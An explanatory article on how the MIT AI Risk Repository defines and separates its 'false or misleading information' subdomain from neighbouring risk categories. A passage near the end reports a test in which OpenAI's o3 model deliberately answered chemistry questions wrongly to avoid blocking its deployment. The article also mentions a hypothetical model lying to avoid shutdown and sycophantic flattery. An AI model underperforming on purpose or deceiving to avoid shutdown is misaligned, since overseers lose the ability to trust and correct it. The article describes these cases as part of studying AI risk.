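# How the MIT AI Risk Repository defines and frames false or misleading information

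## What the AI Risk Repository is and how it was built

"False or misleading information" is subdomain 3.1 of the AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of the risks that researchers, companies and governments have attributed to artificial intelligence. The subdomain covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread falsehoods, and the harm that results when people believe them. It includes a chatbot's mistaken answer about a medicine but not a propagandist's use of the same chatbot. The wording of the definition matters because any claim about how common or how neglected the risk is depends on which cases are counted.

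Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing, maintain the AI Risk Repository with colleagues at the University of Queensland. Their wider project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses the same categories to sort reported AI incidents and to map laws and policies. Companies have borrowed the categories too. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, the head of AI at Credo AI, a firm that sells AI governance tools, says the repository gave the firm a starting point for its own risk taxonomy.

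### One word, several risks

The project began in response to inconsistent vocabulary. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, points out that people who write about AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The team's earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), gives "privacy" as an example of a term whose meaning varies across classifications.

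Documents on AI risk also use different terms for false information. A 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind uses the heading "Misinformation Harms". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a later survey by Wang and colleagues that instead lists "hallucinations", the usual name for fluent output with no basis in fact. Slattery and colleagues found subdomain 3.1 in both documents. A search for only the word "misinformation" could easily miss the second, and a count of every use of that word might well combine chatbot errors with election propaganda.

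The team adapted its definition of "AI risk" from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association. It defines the term as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This very broad definition sets no minimum probability or severity, so it covers a wrong train time as well as a failure in a weapons system. The database does not record likelihood or severity either, which the team acknowledges as a limitation. A large number of entries under a heading therefore shows that authors often name the risk, but is not evidence that the risk is severe.

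### Finding the documents

Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol in advance and ran their main search on 4 April 2024. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. The query combined a term for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard", and covered only documents in English.

The team included only documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks, and the classification had to cover several industries and places. They excluded documents about a single tool. After registering the protocol, they added a rule excluding classifications confined to one category of risk, to keep only the most relevant material. This rule would exclude even a good, detailed typology of the factual errors that chatbots make. The repository's material on false information (subdomain 3.1) therefore comes mostly from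 people surveying AI risk in general, and much less from specialists in factual accuracy.

Two authors screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from the screeners' decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. They labelled a random 1% of the search results to train it and planned to stop once several conditions were met, including 50 irrelevant records in a row. The team had four key papers that the search should find. The first model ranked one of them several thousand places down, which the team attributed to a bug. They switched to a neural network, which placed that paper within its first two records. One author then read the full texts, and a second reader checked 10% of them and agreed every time.

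The team next read the reference lists of the documents they had accepted and looked up later work that cited them. They also sent their preliminary list to the documents' authors and other experts, and asked what was missing. The full search produced the 43 source documents of the first version.

Expert consultation has continued since then, partly through a public form on the project's website. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. From then until December 2025, it received 78 and accepted 9. These 31 additions make up about two fifths of the present collection. All had to meet the eligibility criteria, but this process is harder to reproduce than a database search because it depends on who has heard of the project and chooses to write in.

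### Copying the risks as worded

Five authors extracted the risks into a spreadsheet, noting each one's name, description and page number. They kept each source's wording and tried not to add their own interpretations. They borrowed this principle from grounded theory, a social-science approach that builds categories from the material under study. Each category or subcategory they extracted is a risk record.

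The number of records does not equal the number of distinct dangers. A source document that divides a topic finely yields more records than one that covers it under a single heading, and the repository deliberately keeps the overlaps. For example, it includes three related taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, as separate sources. The extractors worked individually and met regularly to settle doubts. The authors concede that having two people extract each document would have lowered the chance of error or bias.

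### Best-fit framework synthesis

Because the team copied the records faithfully, its spreadsheet still contained the inconsistency the team wanted to fix. Seven authors sorted the records using best-fit framework synthesis, a review method that starts with one existing framework and revises it until it fits all the collected material. Health researchers had earlier used the method to review people's views on taking preventive drugs.

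In this method, reviewers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to place the collected risks in it. They look for themes among the risks that don't fit, then revise the framework to include them by rewriting a category, adding a new one or rearranging the structure. They repeat the coding and revision until the framework covers all the relevant risks.

Starting from an existing framework is quicker than deriving categories from hundreds of separate entries, and the result tends to be coherent. But the categories then reflect that framework's point of view. Slattery and colleagues call this a "lens" and admit that it may separate their synthesis from the outlook of the original documents. To address this, they coded each risk by its exact wording and avoided guessing what its authors had meant. This guards against misreading an entry but does less to address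 the choice of categories. Reviewers who start with a heading for misinformation will consider whether each doubtful entry belongs under it, but they might never have created that heading if they had started with, say, a scheme arranged by who suffers the harm.

### Why there are two taxonomies

The team had hoped to build a single classification, but the source documents classified risks in different ways. Some described how, when or why a risk comes about, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others named particular hazards and harms, with categories such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data", and did not explore their causes. The causal categories were too vague to organise specific harms, and the lists of harms had no place for general statements about causes. So the team built one taxonomy for causes and another for hazards and harms, and a record can be classified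 in both.

The starting point for the Causal Taxonomy was a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which lays out eight pathways to dangerous AI. The pathways combine two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: deliberate human action, human mistakes, the environment, and the AI system becoming dangerous independently. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose".

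When three authors tried to code real records with this scheme, they found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing as well. They proposed asking who the actor was instead, and this became the factor called "entity" in the final taxonomy. After three rounds of revision, the taxonomy had three factors, each with three levels.

| Factor | Level | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
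| Entity | Human | A decision or action by people causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The source document does not make the intent clear |
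| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The source document gives no clear time, or the risk occurs at both stages |

All of these levels describe how a source document presents a risk, which may differ from what would cause the risk in practice. An AI system can have intent, as a person can, because it can also pursue a goal. Yampolskiy did not define "deployment", and Slattery and colleagues took it to mean the point when end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

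The Domain Taxonomy, which used the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy as its starting framework, sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Each domain has subdomains. Those under misinformation are 3.1, on false or misleading information, and 3.2, on personalised content that leaves groups of people without a shared picture of reality.

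Each record is coded under both taxonomies. If a source document warns that a medical chatbot may accidentally give patients the wrong dose of a drug, a coder would put the record in subdomain 3.1 and mark the entity as AI, the intent as unintentional and the timing as post-deployment. Users can then filter the database by any combination of these labels, for instance to find the few documents that trace false information to decisions made before deployment.

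### Misinformation and disinformation

In ordinary usage, misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads deliberately, so a reader could reasonably expect to find it in the misinformation domain.

Slattery and colleagues limit subdomain 3.1 to risks that occur accidentally. They place "the deliberate propagation of false or misleading information" in subdomain 4.1, which belongs to the malicious actors domain and also covers surveillance and large-scale influence. In practice, the repository therefore uses "misinformation" for unintentional false or misleading information. This is easy to overlook in the short summaries on the project's website. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the summary of the misinformation domain describes AI systems generating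 or spreading false information but does not mention intent, while the description of subdomain 3.1 includes the word "inadvertently".

The same false statement could belong in either 3.1 or 4.1, depending on whether someone meant to deceive. If a chatbot with outdated training data gave a voter the wrong date for an election, the repository would put the case in 3.1. It would put the case in 4.1 if a campaign operative had the chatbot write posts announcing that wrong date to keep the other party's supporters at home. The wording could be identical, and a voter who believed it would miss the election in both cases.

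### How the repository has grown

The 2024 preprint describes 777 risks from 43 source documents, in 23 subdomains. The 2026 paper, published in the journal *Patterns* on 30 March, describes 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in 24 subdomains. The extra subdomain, 7.6, covers risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. The misinformation domain still has the same two subdomains, and the description of 3.1 did not change.

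Most of the growth came in versions 2 and 3. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, version 2 added 13 documents and about 300 risk categories in December 2024, and version 3 added 9 documents and about 600 categories in April 2025. Version 4 added 9 documents and about 200 categories on 4 December 2025. It is still the latest release on the project's website, and the 2026 paper gives the same number of source documents as version 4. Some pages on the website still list more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, a count that predates version 4.

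## The definition and its origin in the Weidinger taxonomies

The short definition of subdomain 3.1 has one sentence on an AI system's output and its effect on what users believe, and another on the harm people can suffer when they act on those beliefs. Most of the definition's wording has a counterpart in two earlier DeepMind papers, and parts of it are hard to understand without them.

The definition applies to AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread" information, which rules out deliberate falsehood. A chatbot that invents a court case generates a falsehood, while a search assistant that repeats a website's error spreads an existing one, and both fall under 3.1.

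The information must be "incorrect or deceptive". Slattery and colleagues do not explain why they chose "deceptive", which normally implies intent, for a definition that also includes "inadvertently". They probably meant something similar to Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), whose *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* uses "deception" for any case in which a model's output causes a false belief in a user. On that reading, "deceptive" information includes true statements that mislead people, such as a chatbot's accurate list of a drug's benefits that omits a dangerous interaction.

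False or misleading information can produce "inaccurate beliefs in users" and "undermine their autonomy", which here means their ability to make free and informed choices. A patient who picks a treatment because of a wrong survival figure has not made an informed choice. The definition seems to count this as a loss even if the treatment works.

The second sentence also covers "physical, emotional, or material harms" to people who make decisions based on false beliefs. Read literally, it includes only harm to the person who makes the decision, not harm to others, such as a child whose parent gives them the wrong dose of medicine.

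### From output to harm

The definition describes a causal chain from an output to a false belief, then to a decision and finally to harm. The 2021 paper gives an invented example in which a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether their health is at risk. The model replies that they are probably just hungover. These are symptoms of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst, and the user needs emergency care. The reply leads the user to believe that the symptoms are harmless, so they might decide to stay at home and suffer physical harm as a result. The output would not cause this harm if the user distrusted it and called an ambulance.

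Under the definition, false information "can" have these effects but doesn't have to, so a source document that mentions false outputs but not their effects can still supply a record for 3.1, as Wang and colleagues' entry on hallucinations does.

Whether an output creates a false belief depends partly on how much the user trusts the system. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more, but they offer no data for this. The better model makes one fiftieth as many errors, so it would do more harm overall only if people acted on its errors more than 50 times as often, or if those errors had much worse consequences. That could happen if people consulted the better model about their medication and used the worse one only for fun.

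The chain also gives a reason to exclude nonsensical output, which the 2021 paper leaves out because it is unlikely to make anyone believe something false. The repository's longer description of 3.1 nevertheless includes "unintelligible" content. Such content may be useless or annoying, but it is hard to see how it would lead to the harms in the definition.

### The longer description

This longer description, a paragraph in the supplement to the 2026 paper, covers output that is factually incorrect, misleading, poorly researched or unintelligible. It also lists four common causes, which Slattery and colleagues took from surveys of language-model risks by Cui and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

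One cause of false information is noisy training data. If the text a language model learns from contains errors, the model can learn to repeat them. Another cause is random sampling. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the system usually chooses among the likely words partly by chance. This makes the text more varied, but it can also produce a wrong date when the right one was more probable.

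The third cause is outdated knowledge. A model trained before a regulator withdrew a drug may still recommend it. The last cause is fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour) that encourages sycophancy. If this training rewards answers that people like, the model may learn to agree with a user's mistaken claim instead of correcting it.

The list omits the cause that the DeepMind papers treat as most basic. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models learn which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. Removing every falsehood from the training data would not solve this problem. In an example from the 2021 paper, a model learns from two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may then rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite probable, although nothing in the data supports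 it.

Both papers also cite an experiment by Kassner and Schütze, who found that the language models ELMo and BERT could not reliably tell statements like "birds can fly" from their opposites. Those models date from 2018 and were far smaller than current ones, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems, but the argument about Leila's cat does not depend on a model's size. Slattery and colleagues call their four causes "common", which allows for others. Readers who take the list as complete might wrongly conclude that clean, up-to-date data and better fine-tuning are enough to prevent falsehoods.

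The longer description singles out mental health, physical health, law and finance as high-stakes fields, but does not limit the risk to them. The 2021 paper explains that wrong answers can also cause harm in subjects that seem harmless. For example, someone driving in a new country could cause an accident by following a chatbot's wrong answer about traffic rules.

The repository's example is a language model that gives misleading information about the use of medical drugs. A consumer who follows it may harm "themselves or others", so the longer description does cover the child in the dosing case. The repository credits the example to Sun and colleagues, who assessed the safety of Chinese language models.

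### Misinformation in the two DeepMind papers

Weidinger and colleagues wrote the 2021 paper between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They wanted to map the risks of large language models early enough to guide developers. They described 21 risks in six areas. One area, "Misinformation Harms", contained three risks, all of which they classed as already observed.

The first risk was the spread of false or misleading information. Their example was a model that wrongly tells a user that people drive on the right in the UK. They were concerned about effects on society as well as the user's false belief. A model can increase polarisation by making people more confident in unfounded opinions, and widespread misinformation can erode trust in shared sources of knowledge.

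The Weidinger taxonomies list material harm from false or poor information separately, with medicine and law as the main examples. A wrong dosage could injure a patient. Someone given bad legal advice about owning drugs or weapons might unknowingly commit a crime.

The remaining risk was that a model might lead users to do something unethical or illegal. In the paper's example, a user asks what to do about constant fights with their wife, and the model cites fabricated research to suggest that "physical escalation" helps.

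The 2022 paper, a conference version of the same work, keeps only two misinformation categories, the spread of false information and material harm. It reduces the risk of unethical actions to a short passage under material harm. As evidence for material harm, both papers cite a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The chatbot answered "I think you should". This is terrible advice more than a factual error, so DeepMind's material-harm category was broader than false information from the beginning.

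The 2022 paper also introduces the area by limiting misinformation to output produced "without malicious intent of the user", a condition that the 2021 paper leaves until its section on malicious uses. The repository's "inadvertently" is slightly stricter, because it would also exclude output from a system that a developer built to mislead innocent users.

### Why the repository started from the 2022 paper

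Slattery and colleagues say they chose the 2022 taxonomy as the starting framework for their Domain Taxonomy because its set of categories was among the most comprehensive they found. Many of those categories, including privacy, bias and misinformation, also appeared in other taxonomies. Weidinger and colleagues had revised the taxonomy over several publications, and it and its related papers were among the most cited in the review. Slattery's team considered these strengths sufficient even though the taxonomy covered only language models.

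The team chose the 2022 paper even though the 2021 paper had more citations (644 against 340 on Google Scholar in May 2024). These were the two highest totals in the collection. The team does not explain its choice, but presumably wanted the revised and formally published version. The choice mattered less once the team added matching descriptions from the 2021 and 2023 papers to its coding rules.

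Citations show that other researchers had found the scheme useful or at least worth discussing, but not that it divides misinformation in the best way. The team changed that division almost at once.

### Three rounds of revision

Before the first round, the team turned DeepMind's descriptions into coding rules. To decide whether a record counted as "Disseminating false or misleading information", they compared it with a passage assembled from the 2022 paper. The passage covered the absence of malicious intent, the threat to personal autonomy and the erosion of shared knowledge.

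One author, Alexander Saeri, then coded the 777 risks collected for the 2024 preprint, in batches of 100, 100 and 577. After each batch he discussed the results with colleagues, and the team revised the taxonomy. These revisions changed the misinformation domain.

| Stage | Label of 3.1 | Label of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 starting framework | Disseminating false or misleading information | Causing material harm by disseminating false or poor information |
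| After 100 risks | Generating or spreading false information | Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| After 200 risks | False or misleading information | Unchanged |
| After all 777 risks | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the first batch, the risks that most often failed to fit concerned technical failures and security weaknesses, and the team added a new domain for AI safety and performance. They also replaced the separate category for material harm with one for pollution of the information ecosystem. This new subcategory, 3.2, probably came from a theme among misinformation risks that fitted neither existing subcategory. Other additions in this round arose that way, but Slattery and colleagues do not discuss 3.2 individually.

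The team dropped "misleading" from the label of 3.1 in the first round and restored it in the second, without explaining either change. Restoring it matters because a label limited to false information would leave no obvious place for a true but misleading answer.

The second round also removed the verbs from the label, although the short definition still includes "generate or spread". At the time, the team was revising labels and criteria to cover more than text written in response to prompts, because some source documents dealt with other kinds of AI. This may be why they dropped the verbs, but they do not mention this label specifically.

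Coding the largest batch, of 577 risks, did not change the label. This is some evidence that the category works, but the same person coded every batch, and the heading is so broad that almost any false statement would fit it.

The team wrote the short definitions only after this. Another author, Jess Graham, wrote the longer descriptions from the coded risks, and all the authors reviewed them. The published definition of 3.1 therefore summarizes a category that Saeri had already filled. He had worked from criteria that began as DeepMind's text, and some of that text is not in the published definition.

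### What the revisions merged, moved and dropped

Slattery and colleagues do not record what happened to each part of the original categories, but the final wording suggests that they merged material harm into 3.1. The short definition includes such harm, and the longer description cites the 2022 paper for both indirect harm and the danger of bad legal information. A count of records in 3.1 therefore can't separate documents about false beliefs from documents about injuries.

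Other parts seem to have moved to other subdomains. The definition of 3.1 does not mention the erosion of shared knowledge, which fits the new 3.2, or encouragement to act illegally or unethically. The closest match for such encouragement is subdomain 1.2, on toxic content, which includes AI that gives advice or encourages action and has illegal acts among its examples.

Both DeepMind papers describe a special form of misinformation that has no clear counterpart in the repository's definition. In this form, a model presents a majority opinion as fact and so treats minority views as false. For instance, it might give the best-known account of a historical event as the only one. The 2021 paper explains that a competing account may be missing from the training data because people passed it on orally, wrote it in a less common language or faced censorship.

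The same imbalance in the data also causes ordinary errors. The 2021 paper reports that GPT-3 tended to answer "America" when the correct answer was a rarely mentioned place in Namibia. That answer is wrong, so it clearly belongs in 3.1. A majority opinion, by contrast, may be right, wrong or a matter of judgement, and the fault lies in presenting it as settled.

The team based its first coding rules on a passage that included the majority-view case, so such a risk initially belonged in the category that became 3.1. Neither the short definition nor the longer description mentions this case, and the team records no decision to exclude it. Someone using the published wording could still place it in 3.1 as "misleading" information. There is also a good argument for placing it in subdomain 1.1, which covers discrimination and misrepresentation, because the harm falls mainly on minorities.

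### Wider labels, older text

The team tried to reach beyond language models but only partly succeeded. The short definition refers to "AI systems", so it would cover a navigation app that shows a closed bridge as open. The longer description refers throughout to large language models (LLMs). Its account of harm uses the phrase "LLM predictions", which closely follows "LM prediction" in the DeepMind papers. Two of its four causes, random sampling and sycophantic fine-tuning, have little to do with a navigation app. Readers have to rely on the short definition alone for systems of that kind.

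The longer description has also stayed the same while the repository has grown. Its wording in the 2026 paper is the same as in the 2024 preprint, and it cites the same 14 source documents, all from the original 43. Slattery and colleagues have since placed risks from 11 newer documents in subdomain 3.1, but the description cites none of them. The causes, high-stakes fields and drug example it gives all come from documents published by 2024.

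## How the category is separated from other risks

Several subdomains of the repository's Domain Taxonomy involve false information. A scammer's cloned voice, a propaganda campaign and an unreliable legal research tool can all leave people believing something untrue, but each could be classified outside subdomain 3.1. Most of the boundaries depend on whether someone meant to mislead or on which step between the AI's output and the harm a source document emphasises.

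Some of these subdomains are safer to identify by name than by number. Slattery and colleagues number cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3 in the 2026 paper, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative reverses these numbers on its website.

### Individual beliefs and shared reality

The most similar category is the other misinformation subdomain, "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" (3.2). Subdomain 3.1 covers the beliefs an individual forms because of a false or misleading output, while 3.2 covers the effects on society when AI systems give people different pictures of the world. The short definition of 3.2 describes highly personalised misinformation that creates "filter bubbles", in which people see only what fits their existing beliefs.

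In their longer description, Slattery and colleagues say AI could make these bubbles worse than ordinary search and recommendation systems do, because AI systems can adapt more closely to a person's behaviour and it is harder to see how they choose content. Suppose an assistant gave one user only news that favoured a new vaccine and another only news that cast doubt on it. Even if every item were accurate, the two users could disagree about what the evidence shows. The short definition might exclude this case because it requires misinformation, but the longer description would include it. The team worries that groups without a shared reality become more hostile and find it harder to discuss problems such as climate change.

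DeepMind's taxonomy (Weidinger et al., 2022) kept false beliefs and the loss of shared trust together under misinformation harms. There is a good argument for this, since false beliefs can cause the loss of trust. Weidinger et al. (2021) discussed filter bubbles separately, under malicious uses, as an existing problem that a flood of disinformation could make worse.

Because of this division, someone who filtered the database for documents about shared reality would miss the 2021 and 2022 DeepMind papers, although both discuss the loss of shared trust. Slattery's team coded the papers under 3.1 but not under the pollution subdomain. The discussion of trust is part of each paper's entry on disseminating false information, and the team probably coded the entry as a whole.

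### Deliberate falsehoods

Intent separates 3.1 from "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", but it can be hard to establish. Weidinger et al. point out that the same kind of text could be meant as entertainment or as part of a disinformation campaign, and that telling them apart may require knowing the user's intention.

A deliberate falsehood can also spread by accident. Training data includes disinformation, and a model may repeat it to a user who asked an honest question. This fits 3.1 because the AI system spreads the claim "inadvertently", even though its original author lied. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a more innocent example, which began as a joke. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, mistakenly cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

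"Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" covers people who use AI to gain a personal advantage over others, such as a scammer who imitates a relative's voice to ask for money or a student who passes off a chatbot's essay as their own. The essay could be accurate, because the deception is about who wrote it. The boundary between fraud and disinformation is less clear, since the longer description of the disinformation subdomain also uses phishing as an example, but phishing would fall outside 3.1 in either case.

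Other researchers have applied the intent boundary in different ways. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the two misinformation subdomains to define the scope of a case study that leaves out deliberate disinformation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares the repository with a taxonomy based on Reddit discussions and matches subdomain 3.1 with hallucinations, deepfake abuse and political propaganda. Deepfake abuse and propaganda are usually deliberate, so the repository's definitions would place most of them outside 3.1. A loose match may be good enough for the comparison's purpose, which was to check whether the Reddit taxonomy covered the same risks as the repository, but not for counting how often people mention accidental falsehoods.

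### Overreliance, weak capability and other neighbours

"Overreliance and unsafe use" emphasises the user's misplaced trust. In the repository's example, a person in a mental health crisis who has formed a connection with an AI system asks it for therapy and receives insensitive or destructive advice. The advice might contain no false statements. If it did contain one, the record could reasonably go in 3.1 instead.

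"Lack of capability or robustness" is broader than "False or misleading information" and covers systems that fail at their intended task because they lack a skill, meet unfamiliar conditions or have a design error. For example, a delivery robot that mistakes a window for a door fails without giving anyone false information. The two subdomains overlap when the system's task is to provide information. Shao cites research in which OpenAI's transcription system Whisper added fabricated content to transcripts of medical conversations. A source document could present this as poor performance or as false information, and a coder would have to classify it according to the document's emphasis.

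The category also overlaps with "Exposure to toxic content", whose longer description includes "misleading high-risk advice". The repository's example for 3.1, misleading advice about medical drugs, seems to fit there too. If a chatbot made more mistakes in Javanese than in English, the inequality would point to "Unequal performance across groups", but each mistake would still be false information.

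The privacy subdomain covers sensitive information that an AI system leaks or "correctly" infers. An incorrect guess about someone's sexual orientation doesn't fit there, although Weidinger et al. warn that people may believe such a guess and discriminate because of it. The guess could go in 3.1 or in the subdomain on unfair discrimination. If an attacker tampered with a model's training data to make it give false answers, the risk would probably fit best in the subdomain on security vulnerabilities, even though users would experience the result as misinformation.

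Other subdomains concern conditions that make falsehoods more likely or harder to correct. Competition between developers can lead them to release error-prone systems, and a lack of transparency can prevent users from finding the errors. Interacting AI systems can also develop cascading failures, which might include one system passing a false claim to the next. A document mainly about one of these conditions would belong under competition, transparency or multi-agent risks.

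### One subdomain for each risk

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span more than one of their domains. They say, for instance, that AI-generated disinformation could be relevant to both the misinformation and malicious actors domains. They still file each risk in "the single most relevant category". One reviewer chooses the category and discusses it with the team where necessary.

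This rule keeps the database simple because each record counts once, but it hides overlaps. In the Causal Taxonomy, a risk that fits several levels of a factor goes under "Other", so users can see that it did not fit neatly. The Domain Taxonomy has no such label, so a record that barely belongs in 3.1 looks the same as one that clearly does, and a record that narrowly missed 3.1 does not appear there.

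*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) cites a repository record of the risk that AI-generated content can lead to false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The repository files the record under discrimination and toxicity, but a language model that the researchers used to re-sort the records classified it as misinformation. Both classifications are defensible because the record lists all three harms.

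In that test, the language model disagreed with the repository on 26 risks that it placed under misinformation, 32 that it placed under malicious actors and 22 that it placed under AI system safety. On closer review, the researchers concluded that these disagreements were not necessarily errors. They compared whole domains, so the test can't show how reliable the boundary between the two misinformation subdomains is. Slattery's team names as a limitation that it has not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently.

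Other research has also adopted the single-category approach. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), researchers assigned each of 300 harmful effects of AI reported in the news to one of the repository's seven domains by hand, then told the language model GPT-4o to choose only one domain for each as well. A report about a chatbot that gave false and racist answers would therefore count as misinformation or discrimination, but not both.

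### An invented court case

Small changes in a scenario can move a risk between subdomains. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot invents a court case and presents it to a user as real. Slattery and colleagues do not discuss this example, so the table applies their published definitions to it.

| What happens | Most likely subdomain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot invents the case by mistake | False or misleading information | High |
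| A lawyer cites the case in court without checking it | Overreliance and unsafe use, or false or misleading information | Low |
| A campaigner orders hundreds of false stories about the case | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | High |
| Many such texts make the public distrust all legal news | Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Moderate |
| The model invents the case to mislead its user in pursuit of its own goal | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Moderate |

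The lawyer is the hardest case to classify. The definition of 3.1 includes people who make decisions based on false beliefs, which describes the lawyer exactly. But a document that presented lawyers' trust in chatbots for work they should check as the risk would fit overreliance better. The events could be the same under either category, so a coder could only go by which part the document presents as the risk.

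The campaigner's case is clear because of its scale and intent. If the campaigner ordered only one false story to damage a rival, that might count as targeted manipulation instead, but it would still be in the malicious actors domain.

Whether the loss of public trust belongs in the pollution subdomain is less certain, because the subdomain's short definition requires personalisation and the texts in the example are not personalised. But the longer description also mentions AI-generated clickbait that makes people distrust information and important institutions, which is much closer to this case.

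### Whether an AI system can deceive inadvertently

The last row of the table depends on whose intent matters. Weidinger et al. rule out malicious intent only on the user's part, so their misinformation harms would still include a model that deceived an innocent user without anyone asking it to. They probably did not have such systems in mind, since in the 2021 paper they set aside risks that depended on capabilities they expected to be several years away.

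The word "inadvertently" in the repository's short definition seems to exclude a system that misleads people on purpose. The longer description is less clear on this point, because it contrasts accidents only with harm that humans intend. The team still coded a small share of the records in 3.1 as intentional.

Two other subdomains explicitly cover deception, which is a better reason to place such a case elsewhere. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" includes systems that deceive people to achieve their own goals. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" includes the ability to deceive where its use, by a criminal or by the system itself, could contribute to mass harm. A report that a model had lied to avoid being shut down would fit the first subdomain, and a warning that a model could lie convincingly would fit the second.

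OpenAI described a real example in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a report on tests it ran with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model found documentation indicating that a high score in chemistry would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to get some questions wrong, and it then did so. Someone who saw only the answers might have taken them for ordinary mistakes and classified them under 3.1, but the reasoning makes the subdomain on conflicting goals a much better fit. The test was artificial, so it is weak evidence of how often models do this in normal use, but it shows that the right category can depend on evidence most users never see.

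Sycophancy is harder to place. The repository lists training that encourages it as a cause of false information in 3.1, but also counts any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional. If winning approval is the model's goal, its agreement with a user's mistake may not be inadvertent. The placement makes more sense if the model has simply picked up a habit of agreeing than if it can tell that the user is wrong and chooses to flatter them.

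### Misinformation and hallucination

The repository uses "misinformation" to mean accidental falsehoods, which is one of several definitions in the research literature. Shao uses the word for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether it results from ignorance, error or deliberate deception, so disinformation is a type of misinformation. Under this definition, the campaigner's false stories and the chatbot's invented case are both misinformation, whereas the repository puts them in different domains.

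Shao also separates AI hallucinations from human misinformation. People spread falsehoods because of biases, motivated reasoning or a wish to deceive, while a language model produces them by predicting likely words, without beliefs or a desire to persuade. Shao is not entirely consistent, calling hallucination "a distinct form of misinformation" at the start of the essay and different from misinformation at the end. Shao argues that fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy may be insufficient for errors that come from training data or the way a model generates text, because these measures often assume a human communicator with intentions.

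This is a good reason to keep hallucinations separate when choosing remedies. A company might connect its chatbot to a legal database to stop it inventing court cases, but that would do nothing about people who spread rumours on social media. Shao's broader definition of misinformation is also useful to researchers who want to measure how much false content people encounter, because they often can't find out why someone posted it.

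The repository's usage is better suited to a catalogue of AI harms. A person who believes an invented case is misled in the same way whether the model made it up or copied it from an unreliable website, so it makes sense to keep both in 3.1. It also makes sense to keep deliberate campaigns separate, because preventing them may involve monitoring users and restricting access, while preventing accidents mainly requires more accurate systems and more careful use. However, the repository's figures for "misinformation" are not comparable with those from research that uses Shao's definition, even when both concern the same AI systems.

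## How the risks are coded and how often they appear

### One record, step by step

In 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, published *Generating Harms*, a report on generative AI. One of the report's entries is now a risk record in subdomain 3.1. The record's text and labels appear on the *Misinformation* page of PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that republishes the database.

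The record keeps EPIC's heading, "Information Manipulation", and subheading, "Misinformation". EPIC warns that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard can produce harmful misinformation, and that polished writing and a mix of true facts make the errors more believable. In its example, an AI-generated list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone included a law professor whom nobody had accused.

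A coder chose an entity, an intent, a timing and a subdomain, and EPIC's wording suggests the reason for each choice. The entity is AI because EPIC wrote that the tools themselves produce the misinformation. The intent is coded as unintentional because of the phrase "even without the intent to lie or mislead". The timing is post-deployment because the public was already using both chatbots. "False or misleading information" is the best subdomain because EPIC ruled out an intent to mislead and did not mention personalised content.

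Different wording about the same events could have led to different labels. If EPIC had blamed companies for releasing chatbots they knew were unreliable, the coder would probably have chosen "human" as the entity. A coder who read only the heading "Information Manipulation" might have put the record under disinformation.

The example is also slightly broader than the short definition of 3.1, which describes harm to people who act on their own false beliefs. The main victim is the professor, who presumably knew the accusation was false.

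### How source documents present the risk

EPIC's record presents the risk as something an AI system causes unintentionally, which is the most common combination of entity and intent in subdomain 3.1. Slattery and colleagues report that 55% of the subdomain's records present the risk this way. The table uses the 2026 figures to compare 3.1 with the other misinformation subdomain, with disinformation and with the whole database.

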